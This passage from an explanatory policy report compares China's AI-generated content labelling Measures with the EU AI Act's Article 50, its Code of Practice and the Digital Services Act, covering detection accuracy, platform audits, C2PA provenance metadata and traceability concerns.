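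The volume of uploads explains part of the difficulty. OCPL puts it at over 9 million posts a day on Xiaohongshu and more than 130 million videos a day across the Chinese internet. Xiaohongshu reported handling over a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake AI-generated posts. At OCPL's daily rate, those fake posts were about one in every 7,000 uploaded in that time, and nobody has published an estimate of how many fakes the platform missed.

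Partly edited images are especially hard to detect. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on entirely AI-generated images but only 55% on real photographs that AI had partly altered. Detectors trained on one model's output can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models. This research did not test the systems that Chinese platforms use, which could perform better or worse.

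Platforms also make the opposite error, flagging human-made work as AI-generated. Users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that the platforms have flagged texts they wrote themselves, often because the texts followed a popular template. Digital artists have received notices that their work "may contain AI", and some now livestream themselves drawing to prove that it does not. At this scale, even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of human-made videos would mislabel around a million a day.

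A platform can miss less synthetic content by accepting more wrongful flags, or the reverse, and its choice depends partly on its business. Xiaohongshu relies on personal recommendations and conversation between real people, so automated accounts threaten its business. OCPL suggests that platforms that earn money from traffic may be more willing to tolerate synthetic content. Regulators have not set a minimum accuracy for detection or a limit on how often a platform may wrongly flag its users.

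According to OCPL, the authorities accept some non-compliance and use recurring campaigns to limit it. The large removals every few months in 2026 and the mild sanctions for the biggest company involved fit this explanation. They would also fit a regulator that wants full compliance but lacks the means to check for it. The CAC's published figures are consistent with both explanations.

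## Comparison with the EU rules that began to apply in August 2026

The EU's labelling rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, eleven months after the Measures took effect. They bind fewer people than the Chinese rules but allow much larger fines. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, divides the labelling duties between providers, who offer AI systems under their own name, and deployers, who use those systems professionally.

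### Article 50 step by step

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted on 20 July, give the most detailed interpretation of Article 50 of the EU AI Act. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice decides the article's meaning in the end.

Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under Article 50(2), providers must also mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and give people a way to detect the mark. The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Robustness includes resistance to ordinary changes, such as compression, and to deliberate attacks.

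The marking duty does not apply to standard editing (such as spell-checking or noise reduction), changes that leave the substance of the input intact, or systems authorised by law for fighting crime. The Commission also excludes source code and very short outputs such as single words.

Deployers must add a visible or audible disclosure in two cases. The first is a deepfake, meaning an AI-generated or manipulated image, audio recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic picture of an imaginary flooded street would therefore probably count, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. Plainly artistic, satirical or fictional works still need a disclosure, but it can take a form that does not spoil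 the work.

The second case is AI-generated or manipulated text that informs the public on a matter of public interest, such as a summary of a news article about a town council's decision. The deployer can omit the label if a human has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts. The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The Measures have no such exception, although separate state rules on news publishing can take precedence over them.

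#### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, delayed part of Article 50. According to the law firm Cooley, it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It gave providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). Providers of newer systems had to comply from 2 August, and deployers received no extension.

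Under the EU rules, images, audio and video generated before 2 August 2026 need no mark or label, but older AI text on matters of public interest needs a label if the deployer publishes it after that date. In China, by contrast, the CAC told short-video platforms to review their existing videos.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 does not specify a file format or the wording of a label. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies much of this detail. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (10 June 2026). The Commission and the AI Board have since accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. If a company signs the Code, regulators will mainly check whether it follows it. Other companies have to show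 that their own methods are adequate.

Under the main commitments described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law-firm analysis, providers generally need two layers of marking. The first is metadata with a digital signature and a time stamp. The second is a watermark that people cannot perceive, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process).

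Providers must also offer a detection tool, in principle for free. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if the tool is costly to run. By 2 February 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that a journalist checking a picture does not have to try each company's tool.

The Code offers deployers three icons: one for content made entirely by AI, one for content that AI only altered, and a plain AI symbol that links to further information. They can use an equivalent label if it meets the Code's design and placement rules. A publisher that relies on human review must identify who holds editorial responsibility and document its review process, but it does not have to record each review.

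According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November: 103 signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers, and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo signed both sections. ByteDance, xAI and Midjourney were not on the list but must still comply with Article 50 when they offer generative systems in the EU.

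### The two systems side by side

| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Text, images, audio and video, including virtual reality |
| Visible label | Where a service might mislead the public; platforms add notices to AI content they identify | Deepfakes, and unreviewed text on matters of public interest |
| Prescribed format | Set wording, minimum sizes and a seven-field metadata string | None in the Act; the voluntary Code gives specifications and icons |
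| Watermark | Optional | One possible technique under the Act; the Code requires it for most content |
| Platforms | Check metadata, add notices and write their own details into the file | No Article 50 duty for hosting other people's content; the largest must reduce systemic risks under a separate law |
| Ordinary users | Declare AI content and apply the platform's label | No Article 50 duty for purely personal use |
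| Provider's identity in the file | Name or code required | Not required by the Act |
| Main exceptions | Users can request files without a visible label, but the metadata stays | Standard editing, human-reviewed text, crime-fighting; lighter disclosure for art and satire |
| Maximum penalty | 100,000 yuan under the 2021 provisions; suspension of the service under the 2023 measures | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

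The two systems differ most in the marking techniques they require. China requires metadata labels, which are easy to add but also easy to remove, and makes more durable watermarks optional. In the EU, metadata alone will rarely be enough, because the European Commission accepts it only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the vehicle.

China's approach gives developers more certainty because they can check a file against the Standard field by field. The EU's approach allows better techniques, but a company that has not signed the Code cannot be sure in advance that a regulator will accept the technique it chooses.

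The EU's fixed limit of €15 million is roughly a thousand times the highest Chinese fine that clearly applies to labelling. For small and medium-sized companies, however, the EU limit is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €30,000, and a Chinese suspension order could cost it more.

### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

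A platform that only carries other people's content is not a deployer under the AI Act. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require them to.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, partly fills this gap. It requires platforms with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. Under Article 35(1)(k), the measures a platform takes may include marking deepfakes prominently and giving users a tool to indicate such content. This provision covers realistic fakes made with any technology, not only AI.

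*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes the labeling of deepfakes by platforms in the EU as a clear expectation but not a direct legal obligation. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections strengthen the expectation by recommending that platforms label deepfakes and keep the label when users share them again. But a platform can argue that it has reduced the risk in another way, such as by removing deepfakes or showing them to fewer people. In China, a platform that finds the metadata label must label the content and cannot substitute another measure.

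Platforms seem to report removals far more often than labels. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined 153 million moderation decisions in the DSA's public database that platforms had tagged as concerning synthetic media. About 130 million were removals and 1.4 million were labels. Facebook and Instagram submitted nearly all the decisions, and platforms may have removed many items for reasons unrelated to AI, so the figures do not show how often platforms label AI-generated content.

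### One video under both systems

Suppose a private user in France generates a realistic video of a politician giving a speech that never took place, and posts it on a large social platform. The AI system's provider must put a machine-readable mark in the file. The user does not have to label the video, because the European Commission says deepfakes shared on social media in a personal capacity are exempt. Article 50 does not require the platform to read the mark or add a label, although the DSA gives it a reason to. The video could therefore circulate without a visible label even if everyone complied with Article 50.

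If the user earns regular income from the account or made the video for a political party, the user or the party becomes a deployer and must disclose the deepfake when viewers first see it. A lighter disclosure is enough if the video is obvious satire. Other laws, such as those on data protection and personality rights, apply in every case.

For the same video in China, the provider must add a visible label and the metadata string, the user must declare that the video is AI-generated, and the platform must check the metadata and show a notice. If the user strips the metadata and declares nothing, the platform has to rely on any remaining visible label or on detection. A European provider's watermark could still be readable, but the platform would have to check for it.

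Even with the Chinese labels, the video might be taken down, because labelling false content does not make it lawful. If the politician were a Chinese leader, the platform would probably remove the video, and the police might contact the user.

### Audits of Western platforms and detection tools

Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They searched for 15 words related to public risks, such as "flood" and "war", and five related to AI. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, using a codebook based on the Commission's definition of a deepfake. They found 43 deepfakes among the posts from the risk-related searches. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label.

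The number is small, and the coders sometimes disagreed before settling on a classification. They counted a post as synthetic only when they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. The result is decent evidence that many deepfakes on sensitive subjects went unlabelled, but it does not give a rate for any whole platform.

In a second test, on 21 September, the team made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to the four platforms. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files contained detectable signals of AI generation. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X labelled 7 of 17. When the team downloaded its posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could read. Google's tool looks for SynthID, a watermark in the content itself, so this result supports the EU's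 preference for marking content with more than metadata.

Indicator, a publication on digital deception, had found lower rates in the spring, before Article 50 applied. It posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram about 14% (15 of 105). Instagram's much higher score in September may reflect real improvement, but the two tests used different files and tools.

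The detection tools were also incomplete. In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 large providers and found none for seven of them. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every image made by its own company's AI tool. Under EU law, providers of older systems had until December to comply, so a missing detector was not necessarily a breach. California's law, which took effect the same day as the EU rules, did not give large providers this extra time.

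These percentages cannot be compared directly with the Chinese evidence. The newspaper tested Chinese apps in the first month of the Measures, whereas the European audits covered platforms that had been developing labels for years. The 33% figure concerns deepfakes in selected searches, while the Chinese duty also covers AI content that deceives nobody. The upload tests used files with most of their signals intact, whereas OCPL's observations came from browsing videos of unknown origin. The CAC's totals count labels and removals but not the content that platforms missed. A fair comparison would require researchers to upload the same files, with and without metadata, to Chinese and Western platforms in the same week.

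### C2PA and the Chinese format

Many Western companies use C2PA, a provenance standard developed by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. C2PA stores a digitally signed record, called a manifest, in the file, which can show which tool made a picture and how it was later edited. The Code does not require C2PA, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, interprets the Code's wording on provenance as referring to C2PA and related metadata (IPTC, 2026).

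A file marked only under C2PA does not satisfy the Chinese format, even if its manifest identifies the provider and records that AI made the picture, because the manifest has a different structure from the "AIGC" string that the Standard requires.

Conversely, the Chinese string would not satisfy the Code, and probably would not satisfy Article 50(2) itself. It is not a C2PA manifest, and it may have no signature, because its security fields are optional. The Code also requires a time stamp and a watermark.

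A provider can put both marks in one file. The file could then comply with both systems when it leaves the provider but lose its valid C2PA record on its first upload to a Chinese platform. A C2PA signature normally protects a hash of the file's other data. The platform changes that data when it replaces the platform fields in the "AIGC" string, so the C2PA check should fail unless the platform adds a new signed record.

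In the European upload test, platforms labelled only one of seven uploads from Kling AI, a generator owned by the Chinese company Kuaishou, whose files had AI metadata but no C2PA record. They labelled all seven from Google's Gemini, which had C2PA data and a watermark. The missing C2PA record cannot fully explain the difference, because the platforms also labelled three of four uploads from HappyHorse, another tool without C2PA.

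### Traceability and surveillance

OCPL considers China's approach more comprehensive on paper than either Article 50 or the voluntary use of C2PA, because it names a liable party at each layer of the supply chain. If a provider omits a label, the user or the platform should supply it. A person whose cloned voice is used in a fraud also has a better chance of finding out where the recording came from. The EU exempts personal use and leaves labeling optional for platforms, so a private individual's deepfake of a politician could go unlabeled.

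The objection is that the authorities can use the same chain to find someone who has mocked an official or shared an unwelcome account of a disaster. Chinese law restricts political speech far more than EU law does, so the power to trace an author is more dangerous in China, even if the technology is identical.

The label adds less to surveillance than it may seem to, because the police can already ask a platform for the verified identity behind an account. The metadata helps mainly when a file has moved away from the account that first posted it, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. It is therefore more likely to expose careless users than those determined to avoid identification. It is unclear how often investigators use it.

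The EU's marks could in principle become a stronger tracing tool than China's, because watermarks are harder to remove than metadata. A C2PA signature also normally identifies the company that signed the file. But the two systems differ on tracing mainly in their legal rules. The European Commission treats marking as a record of how content was made, not who made it, and advises providers not to process information about the creator when marking content. The Chinese metadata does not contain the user's name either, but the provider must be able to supply it.
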